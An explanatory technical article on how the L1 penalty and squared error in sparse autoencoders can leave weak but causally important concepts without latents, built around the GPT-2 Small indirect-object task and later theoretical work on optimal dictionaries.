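# How sparsity penalties can hide weak but causally important concepts in neural networks

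## How sparse dictionaries split activations into concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one to describe each state as a sum of a few parts from a large set. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each part will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Training minimises the error of the description and the total strength of the parts in it, but neither quantity measures how the larger network uses the state. A concept that is only weakly present in the state may therefore get no part of its own, even when the network's output depends on it.

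### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of n numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and it is a vector in n-dimensional space. A concept is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

SAEs rest on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in this space. When a concept is present, the activation contains a vector in that concept's direction, whose length is the concept's magnitude. The whole activation is the sum of these vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for this picture, including the well-known result that the word vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" give roughly the vector for "queen". The paper also argues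 that this picture is to be expected, because most of a network's computation is linear and a neuron in the next layer can respond in one step to a concept that lies along a direction. Days and months are apparent exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which they lie on circles in a plane, though researchers dispute whether such circles are basic units or combinations of simpler ones.

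A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and for any fixed tolerance their number grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, because when one is present, a readout along an overlapping direction also picks up some signal.

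Interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues study the smallest case, two concepts stored in one dimension. Each is independently present with probability p. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so its single number is the first minus the second. A nonlinear readout recovers the first concept by keeping the number if it is positive and returning zero otherwise. It recovers the second the same way, with the sign reversed. Both readings are right unless the two concepts occur together and cancel. At p = 0.01 that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readings capture about 99% of each concept's variance. A linear readout captures only half, however small p is.

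Networks can learn such arrangements during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

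Superposition offered an explanation for why many neurons, the individual coordinates of certain layers, respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Several researchers now doubt the explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

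These results concern the neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Many SAEs are instead trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, where individual coordinates have no special status. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, these results weaken the case for dictionaries of MLP activations much more than for dictionaries of the residual stream.

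### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each latent. A latent is a unit of the SAE, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies from input to input. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

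$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \lVert d_i \rVert = 1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. Training determines the matrix W_enc, the bias vectors b_enc and b_dec, and the directions d_i. The directions together form the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than the activation has dimensions, since the aim is to give each concept its own direction. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

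Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the L1 penalty, with λ setting its weight. The factor of 2 is for convenience, since it cancels when one differentiates the squared error. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations, write λ where the formula above has 2λ, and Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector, so values of λ from different papers may not be directly comparable.

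Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, because a short list of parts is easier to interpret. That number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise by gradient descent, so they penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate latent strengths, an effect called shrinkage.

Fixing each direction at unit length prevents training from lowering the penalty without making the activations sparser. If lengths could vary freely, a latent with strength 4 and a direction of length 1 could change to strength 2 and length 2. The reconstruction would stay the same, but the latent's penalty would halve. Repeating the step would drive the penalty towards zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by letting the lengths vary but multiplying each strength by the length of its direction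 inside the penalty.

Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK selects the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets a complicated input use more than a simple one. JumpReLU sets a latent's strength to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths. All three still measure reconstruction quality by squared error.

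Researchers applied dictionary learning to word vectors before they applied it to transformers. Sharkey and colleagues then used an SAE on a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues later studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in detail, focusing mostly on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for a given token, and together these latents explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

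### Measuring a dictionary

Two of the standard measures are computed only from activations and their reconstructions. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of an activation from the mean activation.

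Other measures involve running the larger network. Ablation removes a component, by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or to its average value over a dataset (mean ablation), and records how much the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network computed on an input that differs in a single respect, and records whether the output changes accordingly. Karvonen and colleagues use a finer version that transfers only selected latents. For example, they move latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. A concept's causal effect is the change in the network's output from removing or altering the concept's direction.

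Ablation also provides the baseline for a common summary score, loss recovered. Suppose a language model has a prediction loss of 3.0 when intact, 8.0 when the activation at one site is set to zero, and 3.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces that activation. Zeroing the activation adds 5.0 to the loss, and the reconstruction recovers 4.5 of that, or 90%. Zero ablation and mean ablation give different denominators, so their percentages are not comparable.

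Precision and recall measure how well a latent matches a label such as "this text is French". Precision is the share of the latent's active tokens to which the label applies, and recall is the share of labelled tokens on which the latent is active. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. If a latent is active on 80 tokens, including 60 of the 100 French ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) assigns each latent the description with the highest F1.

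A linear probe is a linear function, fitted to labelled activations without using the dictionary, that predicts whether a concept is present. If a probe succeeds where every latent fails, the information was in the activation but the dictionary did not isolate it. Shi and colleagues report that, in a model trained on chess games, probes identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while the best dictionaries reached 0.48.

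A probe cannot show that the network uses the property it detects. A linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights. The survey also describes an experiment by Gurnee and co-workers on single neurons that detect French. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the larger model, the neuron detected French well but had little effect on the loss by itself.

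### Weak, low-variance, rare and inconsequential

When people discuss what SAEs miss, they often conflate four distinct properties of a concept: low magnitude, low variance, rarity and small causal effect.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its activation just before the answer carries information along two perpendicular directions. One direction represents whether the question uses formal language, a concept that has magnitude 10 and is present in half of the questions. The other represents whether the question contains a negation, which has magnitude 1 and is also present, independently, in half of them. The later layers compute a score of 4 − 8c, where c is the component of the activation along the negation direction, so formality doesn't affect the answer. The score is +4 without a negation, which gives "yes" a probability of 98%, and −4 with one, which gives "no" the same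 probability.

A concept of magnitude m that is present in a share p of inputs contributes p(1 − p)m² to the variance. Formality contributes 25 and negation 0.25, so a dictionary whose only latent exactly reproduces formality explains 99% of the variance. Its decoder bias sets the negation component c to its average, 0.5, for every question, so the score is always zero and the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A dictionary with a latent for negation alone would explain 1% of the variance and preserve every answer. Superposition does not cause this failure, because the two directions are perpendicular.

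How strongly a model represents a concept can differ from how much that concept affects the score. Suppose the model also represents two rarer concepts, strongly representing whether the question is in Welsh and weakly representing whether it asks for something forbidden. When a request is forbidden, the later layers subtract a further 8 from the score.

| Invented concept | Magnitude | Present in | Variance | Effect on the answer when present |
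|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | 10 | 1 in 2 | 25 | none |
| Negation | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | turns "yes" into "no" |
| Welsh | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | none |
| Forbidden request | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | forces "no" |

Welsh is ten times as strong as negation but has only a twenty-fifth of its variance because it is rare. A concept present in every input would have no variance, however strong it was, and the decoder bias would absorb it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are also harder for an SAE to discover because the training data contain few examples of them. That is a reason to collect more data, although more data would not make negation any stronger.

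The size of a concept's causal effect depends on the inputs used to measure it. A forbidden request determines the answer whenever it occurs, but its average effect over all questions is tiny. If a dictionary lost this concept, a score such as loss recovered on ordinary text would hardly change. Any claim that a concept has a small effect therefore has to specify the inputs, as well as the output and the intervention.

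The SAE's loss depends directly on a concept's magnitude and, through the average over inputs, on its frequency, but not on its causal effect. Bricken and colleagues point out that because training doesn't use a direction's effects on the output, those effects can serve as an independent test of the latents. Leaving out causal effect is harmless if the concepts with large effects also have high variance, or if the dictionary is large enough, and λ small enough, for weak concepts to get latents anyway. When neither condition holds, the dictionary can lose a concept that matters. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used the term feature occlusion for the failure to learn latents for a causally relevant concept because a stronger one shares the activation.

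## The original finding: subject names missing from a GPT-2 dictionary

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Makelov and colleagues chose it because other researchers had already worked out how it performs one narrow task. They therefore knew which concepts the model uses for that task and where it uses them, so they could check whether an SAE had found those concepts.

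### The task and the attention head

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject is "John", the name that appears twice. The researchers generated such prompts from three templates and 216 single-token names, with the indirect object and subject introduced in either order. GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct in about 91% of test prompts, and in about 99% it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject.

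To measure causal effects, they used the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities. It averaged 3.3, which makes the indirect object about 27 times as probable as the subject.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with vectors called keys, one for that token and one for each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from the key's token. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the heads that matter for this task. Some of them detect the repeated name. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry its identity and position to the last token, "to". Name mover heads at that token attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers the name mover heads away from the subject.

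The missing names involve L10H0, a name mover head in layer 10. Its query at the last token is a list of 64 numbers representing both names and their order. The subject's identity comes from the S-inhibition heads, and the indirect object's comes from two name movers in layer 9, which have already identified the answer. Each name's part of the query lowers the head's attention to that name, so the head effectively relies on the order of the names to tell them apart.

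Ablating either name in the query changes the logit difference by about 0.5. If the odds start at 27 to 1, this moves them to about 16 to 1 or 45 to 1, depending on the direction. Both names therefore have a causal effect, but neither effect is large enough to change a typical answer through this head alone.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

SAEs are hard to grade because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts. Makelov and colleagues built a substitute for such a list from three attributes that they knew for every prompt: the subject, the indirect object, and which of the two comes first. At a given place in the model, the vector for "the subject is John" is the average activation over prompts with John as the subject, minus the average over all prompts:

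$$u_{S=\text{John}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid S=\text{John}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

Prompts with John as the subject have many different indirect objects, in both orders. Those differences average out and leave what John contributes as the subject. If a linear probe could not read the subject from the activation at all, this vector would shrink to zero as the number of prompts grew. The supervised dictionary reconstructs an activation by adding one vector for each attribute to the overall average:

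$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{order}$$

Each vector has a fixed length, because a name either is the subject or is not. The researchers estimated the vectors from 20,000 prompts and tested whether they could use them to control the model. To change a name, they subtracted its vector from the activation and added the vector for another name. They compared the result with patching in the activation from a prompt that contained the new name. The two methods led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time at every group of heads they tested. This is weaker evidence for the subject than it sounds, because at many of these groups the unedited model's predictions already mostly matched those from patching.

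The dictionary's quality depended on the attributes used to label the prompts. A dictionary based on the first, second and third names in the sentence, regardless of role, approximated the model's behaviour poorly. One based on subject, indirect object and order passed the tests, although the researchers acknowledge that quite different attributes might also pass.

For L10H0's queries, the supervised dictionary has 434 vectors: 216 for subjects, 216 for indirect objects and two for their order. The query space has only 64 dimensions, so these concepts are in superposition.

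The subject and indirect-object roles are unusually well matched for comparison. Both names are in the same activation, each of the 216 names fills each role about equally often, and ablating either role has about the same effect. One known difference is that the indirect-object vectors are slightly longer on average, though lengths in both groups range from roughly 1.5 to 3.5. Because the names fill both roles about equally often, the longer vectors also contribute more variance, so the effects of magnitude and variance cannot be separated here.

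### Varying the dictionary size and the penalty

The experiment used "task SAEs", which were trained only on activations from prompts for this task. A name counted as found in a role if some latent matched it with an F1 of at least 0.5. In their early runs, Makelov and colleagues found latents for almost every indirect object name but for few subject names.

Poor training settings could have caused this, so they trained SAEs with a wide range of settings. They used 100,000 training examples, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of two names and an order. The largest dictionaries had 8,192 latents, about 19 for every vector in the supervised dictionary. Training lasted up to 6,000 passes through the data, and the L1 coefficient varied a hundredfold. The table shows the percentage of names found, first as indirect objects and then as subjects. The coefficients are on the paper's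 own scale, not that of the λ defined earlier.

| L1 coefficient | 1,024 latents | 2,048 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1.0 | 81 / 5 | 82 / 5 | 84 / 9 | 85 / 10 |
| 0.2 | 38 / 1 | 57 / 1 | 63 / 6 | 63 / 6 |
| 0.04 | 4 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 44 / 0 | 54 / 0 |

The SAEs often had as many indirect-object latents as there were names (216), but these covered at most 85% of the names. They never had more than 22 subject latents. With the highest penalty coefficient, neither role had any matching latents.

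A shortage of latents does not explain the gap, since even the smallest dictionary had more than twice as many latents as the supervised one had vectors. Some of the extra latents went to the order of the names. This concept needed only two, but in the same queries the SAEs split it into ten or more. Each of these latents was active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common, and the sets mostly did not overlap. The researchers call this feature over-splitting. It was not simply overfitting, because similar latents appeared when they changed the random seed or the training data. In a toy model with two clusters of points, they also showed that an SAE with 1,000 partly random latents can reach a lower loss than one with a single latent per cluster. An SAE can therefore reduce its loss by adding latents for a concept it already covers, while other concepts have none.

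SAEs can learn subject names in some cases. When the researchers trained SAEs on ordinary web text, the ones for the first-layer heads that detect repeated names contained almost only subject latents, some of which covered groups of names. The activations of those heads mainly represent the repeated name.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes another known failure, feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept takes over the direction of a broader concept that accompanies it. Absorption is unlikely to explain the missing subject names, because the prompts pair subjects and indirect objects at random.

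### Weakening the indirect object

The difference in length suggested an experiment. If the longer indirect-object vectors were crowding out the subjects, shortening them should bring the subjects back. Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction α of the indirect-object vector from every activation:

$$x_\alpha = x - \alpha\, u_{IO}$$

At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at α = 1 the average contribution of the indirect object is removed. They trained SAEs on these modified activations with 1,024 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.2, without tuning the settings. At α = 0, the SAE found about 38% of the indirect objects and 1% of the subjects. As α rose, the share of indirect objects it found fell and the share of subjects rose steadily.

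This experiment is the strongest evidence in the study because it changes the strength of one concept while keeping the prompts and the frequency of every name the same. It also leaves the subject vectors unchanged, which suggests that a subject's chance of getting a latent depends on what else is in the activation.

However, α changes more than magnitude. With 434 vectors in 64 dimensions, subject vectors inevitably overlap with indirect-object vectors, so a latent for "the subject is John" may also respond to some indirect objects. These false positives lower its precision and can push its F1 below 0.5. Removing the indirect objects removes the false positives, so some subjects may have crossed the threshold because their latents became more precise, even if the SAE already represented them.

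Rescaling may also have confounded the result. In their main experiments, the researchers rescaled activations to a standard average length before training. If they did the same after subtracting the indirect-object vectors, the subject vectors became longer relative to the penalty. Removing an equal amount of variance unrelated to the indirect object would have been a useful control.

### A toy model with random vectors

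Makelov and colleagues then asked whether a difference in length could produce the effect by itself. They built artificial activations in four steps:

1. Draw 216 random vectors u in 64 dimensions to stand for the indirect objects, and 216 more, v, to stand for the subjects.
2. Rescale the u vectors so that their average length equals that of the real indirect-object vectors in L10H0's queries, and rescale the v vectors to match the real subject vectors.
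3. Pick one vector from each group at random and add them, so that each activation is x = uᵢ + vⱼ.
4. Train SAEs on these sums and count how many vectors in each group have a matching latent.

The researchers trained SAEs for 1,000 passes through the data in 108 settings, combining three sizes (512, 1,024 and 2,048 latents) with six L1 coefficients from 0.0125 to 2.0, two batch sizes and three learning rates. This time they required an F1 of at least 0.9, which guarantees precision and recall of at least 0.82. The SAEs easily learned one latent for each of the longer vectors but had more difficulty with the shorter ones.

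These data contain no grammar, no name order and no special relationship between particular names. Apart from random variation, the groups differ only in average length, so a modest difference in length is enough to produce some version of the effect.

The effect in the toy model may be a much milder version of the shortage in GPT-2. The researchers add that the effect weakens at lower F1 thresholds and eventually disappears, though they don't specify where. In GPT-2, the shortage was severe at a threshold of 0.5, with the SAEs lacking even a rough match for at least 90% of subjects. In the toy model, many of the shorter vectors apparently did have latents, just less precise ones. Length alone may therefore not account for the whole shortage in L10H0.

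Real subject vectors may have some structure that random vectors lack. For example, they might form clusters, so that one latent could represent several names. Gender is an obvious candidate, because one of the S-inhibition heads that feed L10H0's query was the only head with a significant number of latents for the gender of a name. But adding gender to the researchers' supervised dictionaries brought no further benefit on their tests. That counts against gender as the explanation, though the vectors could still cluster in other ways.

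### What it means for a name to be missing

The count of 22 depends on a strict definition of success. If a latent is active for exactly three equally common names, its recall for each name is 1 and its precision is 1/3. This gives an F1 of exactly 0.5, so all three names count as found. If the latent is also active for a fourth equally common name, the F1 falls to 0.4 and none of the four names counts.

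An SAE could identify every subject and still score zero. If the 216 names were arranged in a grid of 12 rows and 18 columns, with one latent for each row and one for each column, 30 latents would be enough to give every name a unique active pair. Yet no latent would have an F1 above 0.16 for any single name. Makelov and colleagues discuss codes of this type, in which latents represent small, overlapping sets of names. Their SAEs for this task resembled this type of code more than the other arrangements they considered.

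The lengths of the vectors also suggest that information about the subject survived in some form. The subject vectors are nearly as long as the indirect-object vectors, so the subject must account for a comparable share of the variance in the queries. A dictionary that left it out would have a large reconstruction error. In separate runs across the whole circuit, the SAEs with the weakest penalties reconstructed activations very well and recovered almost all of the logit difference, using 20 to 30 active latents per prompt compared with three for the supervised dictionary. If the same was true of the SAEs for L10H0, those with the weakest penalty probably reproduced much of the subject's contribution even though they had no latent for any individual subject.

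In the previous section's negation example, the missing concept had 1% of the variance and vanished from the reconstruction. In L10H0, by contrast, the subject concept is nearly as strong as its rival, but the dictionary lacks a latent that a person could recognise as "the subject is John".

One test in the 2024 preprint does not use F1 scores. Makelov and colleagues tried to change the subject name by swapping up to six latents, choosing whichever ones brought the activation closest to its target. This failed in the queries of the name mover heads. A grid code would have needed at most four changes (two latents removed and two added), so the information was either more spread out than that or partly absent. They later concluded that the way they had chosen SAEs for the editing tests was unfair to SAEs, which weakens this result. The result also concerns several heads at once, not L10H0 alone.

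### The penalty or the squared error

Every SAE in these experiments had both an L1 penalty and a squared-error term, so the study cannot show which of them causes the shortage. The table does make it unlikely that the L1 penalty's cutoff alone is responsible. The penalty switches off latents whose strength would fall below this cutoff, which rises with λ. To remove most subjects but spare most indirect objects, the cutoff would have to fall between two sets of lengths that largely overlap. That might happen at one carefully chosen λ, but the gap between the roles persisted across a 25-fold range, from 0.04 to 1.0.

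As the penalty weakened, the best result for subjects fell from 10% to 6% and then to zero. It should have risen if the cutoff were the whole problem. The penalty could still be responsible, because weakening it has two effects. It lowers the cutoff, but it also reduces the pressure to describe each prompt with a few latents, and without that pressure an SAE is less likely to learn a separate latent for each name. Coverage of indirect objects also fell, from 85% to 54% in the largest dictionaries. The dictionaries may have missed subjects because of the cutoff at high coefficients and because of the reduced pressure at low ones.

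Squared error alone also does not obviously explain the missing subjects. Reproducing a longer vector reduces the error more, which would explain why the SAE learns the indirect objects first, but it does not explain why the SAE learns so few subjects when thousands of latents are available. Overlap between the vectors or the order in which training finds them may matter, but the study tests neither.

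TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, would help settle the question. If they also lacked subject latents in L10H0's queries, the L1 penalty could not be necessary for the effect. If they had subject latents, that would suggest the penalty was responsible, although TopK also changes other aspects of training.

### The published version and the work on TopK

The finding became less prominent between the preprint and the conference paper. The abstract of the May 2024 preprint mentions feature occlusion, describing a causally relevant concept as "robustly overshadowed by even slightly higher-magnitude ones", and the main text has a section on it. The 2025 version, published at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, doesn't use the term in its abstract, which refers only to "the role of feature magnitudes". Its introduction mentions a tendency to learn higher-magnitude concepts and, for lack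 of space, leaves the details to an appendix. The experiments and results are the same, so the move is not a retraction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda also tested TopK SAEs on this task in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), where they searched more carefully for SAEs that were good at editing. To match the supervised edits, they allowed only two latents to change, one removed and one added. TopK SAEs with three active latents mostly did better than Gated SAEs, a design that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Gated SAEs in turn did better than standard L1 SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) also found that TopK SAEs could almost match the supervised dictionaries.

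These results are encouraging for SAEs in general, but they do not show that TopK recovers the missing subjects. The comparison in *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* covers edits to the indirect object and to the order of the names. It omits the subject because making no edit scored almost as well as the supervised edit, which left too little room to tell good SAEs from bad ones. The edits to the indirect object also changed the name movers' outputs, where that name is the main content, rather than their queries, where the two names compete.

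The published paper adds a test in which two concepts do share an activation. Makelov and colleagues took a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories and gave it a prompt about a child who loves a certain animal and a certain sport. The prompt ends with the word "both", where the activation represents the animal and the sport. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16,384 latents on the model's training data. Exchanging up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edits. Occlusion could explain the shortfall, but the researchers did not compare the lengths of the two sets of vectors or count the latents for each concept, so there could be other causes.

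The contrast between subjects and indirect objects comes from one head, one task and one small model, with SAEs trained only on prompts for that task. Most SAEs that researchers use to explore a model are trained on broad text. When the team trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on web text, the ones for the name movers' queries seemed to have latents only for the order of the names, and none for either the stronger or the weaker role. Rarity could explain this result, because sentences like those in the task are uncommon in ordinary text. In the task data, however, each name was equally common in both roles.

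## What the sparsity penalty does to small coefficients

The GPT-2 experiments by Makelov and colleagues did not determine whether the L1 penalty or the squared error kept subject names from getting latents. In cases simple enough to solve exactly, the L1 penalty lowers the strength of every latent by a fixed amount, and a concept whose magnitude is below that amount gets no latent of its own. Most modifications of the SAE correct the reduction in strength but keep some form of cut-off.

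### One concept and one latent

Suppose that activations contain a single concept. With probability p it is present and adds a vector of length c, and otherwise the activation is zero. The SAE has one latent, which points in the concept's direction and has strength f when the concept is present. The loss on such an input is

$$(c - f)^2 + 2\lambda f$$

Its derivative, −2(c − f) + 2λ, is zero at f = c − λ. If c is smaller than λ, this value is negative, which the ReLU rules out, and the best available strength is zero. The optimal strength is therefore

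$$f = \max(c - \lambda,\; 0)$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. If an activation contains several concepts in perpendicular directions, each with its own latent, the loss splits into one term per concept, so the rule applies to each concept independently.

The same calculation shows how much a latent reduces the loss. On an input that contains the concept, the loss is c² without a latent and λ² + 2λ(c − λ) with one, a reduction of (c − λ)². Averaged over all inputs, the reduction is p(c − λ)². For λ = 0.5, the results are as follows.

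| Magnitude c | Latent strength | Share of magnitude lost | Loss saved per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% | 90.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Squared error alone would already make the first concept worth 100 times as much as the second. The penalty raises that ratio to 361.

The formula does not include causal effect, so a latent for the concept with magnitude 1 lowers the loss by 0.25 whether or not later layers use that concept to produce the answer.

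Rarity reduces the benefit of giving a concept its own latent but, unlike low magnitude, doesn't eliminate it. A latent for a concept of magnitude 10 that occurs once in 10,000 inputs lowers the loss by only 0.009 per input on average, but because it does lower the loss, more data or a larger dictionary may help the SAE find the concept. A separate latent for a concept of magnitude 0.4 doesn't lower the loss unless λ is reduced, even if the concept is present in half of the inputs.

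This calculation leaves out the decoder bias, which can reproduce part of a common concept at no cost. If the bias can adjust and p is at most one half, the saving becomes

$$p(1-p)\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{1-p}\right)^2$$

when c exceeds λ/(1 − p), and zero otherwise. For rare concepts the cut-off is still about λ, but for a concept present in half of the inputs it is 2λ. The negation concept in the yes-or-no example has magnitude 1 and is present in half of the questions. At λ = 0.5 it lies exactly on the cut-off, so a latent for negation alone would save nothing, even though negation determines every answer.

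### Why the penalty favours merged concepts

The penalty also affects the latents' directions. Suppose that two perpendicular concepts, with magnitudes 4 and 3, occur together. Two latents, one for each concept, reconstruct their sum exactly with a total strength of 7. A single latent that points along the sum also reconstructs it exactly, but needs a strength of only √(4² + 3²) = 5, so its penalty is lower. If the strengths shrink to their optimal values at λ = 0.5, the loss is 6.5 for two latents and 4.75 for one.

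Merging a weak concept with a strong one adds very little to the loss. If their magnitudes are 1 and 10, a separate latent for the weak concept would need a strength of 1 to reproduce it exactly, while merging the two raises the strength of the strong concept's latent from 10 to only 10.05. Merging also reduces the loss for concepts below the cut-off, which would otherwise be omitted. Omitting a concept of magnitude 0.4 adds 0.16 to the loss, while including it in a merged latent adds about 0.008.

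A dictionary can therefore retain information about a weak concept without having a latent for it. This information would be hard to notice because the merged latent's direction is only about 2 degrees from the strong concept's. A person inspecting the dictionary would probably see two latents for the strong concept and no sign of the weak one.

Merging also requires a latent for every combination of concepts. The number of combinations in which at least one concept is present grows from three with two concepts to 1,023 with ten. In the GPT-2 task, there were far more combinations of names than latents, so the SAE could at best have merged concepts into groups.

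### When a dictionary cannot improve

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to whole dictionaries. The paper uses the same loss but drops the encoder, so the strengths can take whatever non-negative values are best for each input. One of its results gives the conditions under which an additional latent could lower the loss.

Let e be the residual, x − x̂, on some input. Add a latent with unit direction v and give it a small strength f on that input alone. The loss changes by

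$$f^2 - 2f\,(v \cdot e) + 2\lambda f$$

For small f, this is negative only if v · e is greater than λ. The largest possible value of v · e is the length of the residual, which it reaches when v points along the residual. No new latent can help, therefore, if every residual is at most λ long:

$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert \le \lambda$$

Dorrell shows that a locally optimal dictionary that meets this condition is also globally optimal, even compared with dictionaries that contain more latents. Adding latents to represent what is left in the residuals therefore would not lower the loss.

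Soft thresholding means that, at an optimum, each active latent leaves a residual of exactly λ along its direction. If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, the residual must be longer than λ, and adding a latent that merges them would lower the loss. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, at most one latent is therefore active on each input. Activations on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent, and those within λ of the bias activate none. Each latent then represents a combination of concepts, and a weak concept appears only as a slight difference in direction between neighbouring rays.

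The paper also examines an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In that SAE, λ had a median of 2.32, about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. According to the theory, the reconstruction residual should have a component of size λ along the direction of each active latent. The measured median was 2.38, so the SAE's shrinkage was close to the prediction.

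The residuals as a whole were much longer. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained, which implies a typical residual length of about 28, or twelve times λ, so new latents could in principle still have lowered the loss. The residuals might have held a few strong concepts that the SAE had failed to learn, or as many as 150 perpendicular concepts that were each just below the cut-off. Their length alone does not show what they contained.

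### What can stay in the residual

A second condition concerns the latents that a dictionary already has. Suppose that the residual contains a missing concept with direction u. Let s be its contribution on each input, minus its average, and let σ² be the variance of s. An existing latent whose direction d overlaps with u could reproduce part of the concept by varying its strength in step with s. The reconstruction would improve, but the latent would sometimes have to be active on inputs where it is now off, which increases the penalty. Dorrell's condition for the change not to be worthwhile is

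$$-\sigma^2 \cos(d, u) \in \lambda\,[\min s,\; \max s]$$

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which the latent is off. For a concept that is present with probability p, independently of the latent, and overlaps positively with it, the condition reduces to

$$\cos(d, u) \le \frac{\lambda}{(1-p)\,c}$$

At λ = 0.5, a rare concept of magnitude 10 can stay in the residual only if its cosine with every latent is at most about 0.05. This is strict because two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of 0.03 or 0.04, and some of the thousands of latents will have a larger one. A concept of magnitude 1 can stay in the residual with cosines of up to 0.5. Halving a concept's magnitude cuts its variance to a quarter and doubles the maximum cosine, so weaker concepts can stay in the residual more easily. The simplified formula does not apply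 to nested concepts, which occur only when the latent is already active.

Dorrell tested the original condition on the 50 largest directions in the GPT-2 SAE's residuals. On web text and on English, French and German Wikipedia, the residuals would have met the condition even with λ at 19–35% of its actual value. On computer code, which differed from the training data, the residuals narrowly failed the condition because they contained indentation-related patterns that existing latents could have partly reproduced. The test shows that the residuals were stable on familiar text, but it does not identify the concepts in them or measure whether the model used those concepts.

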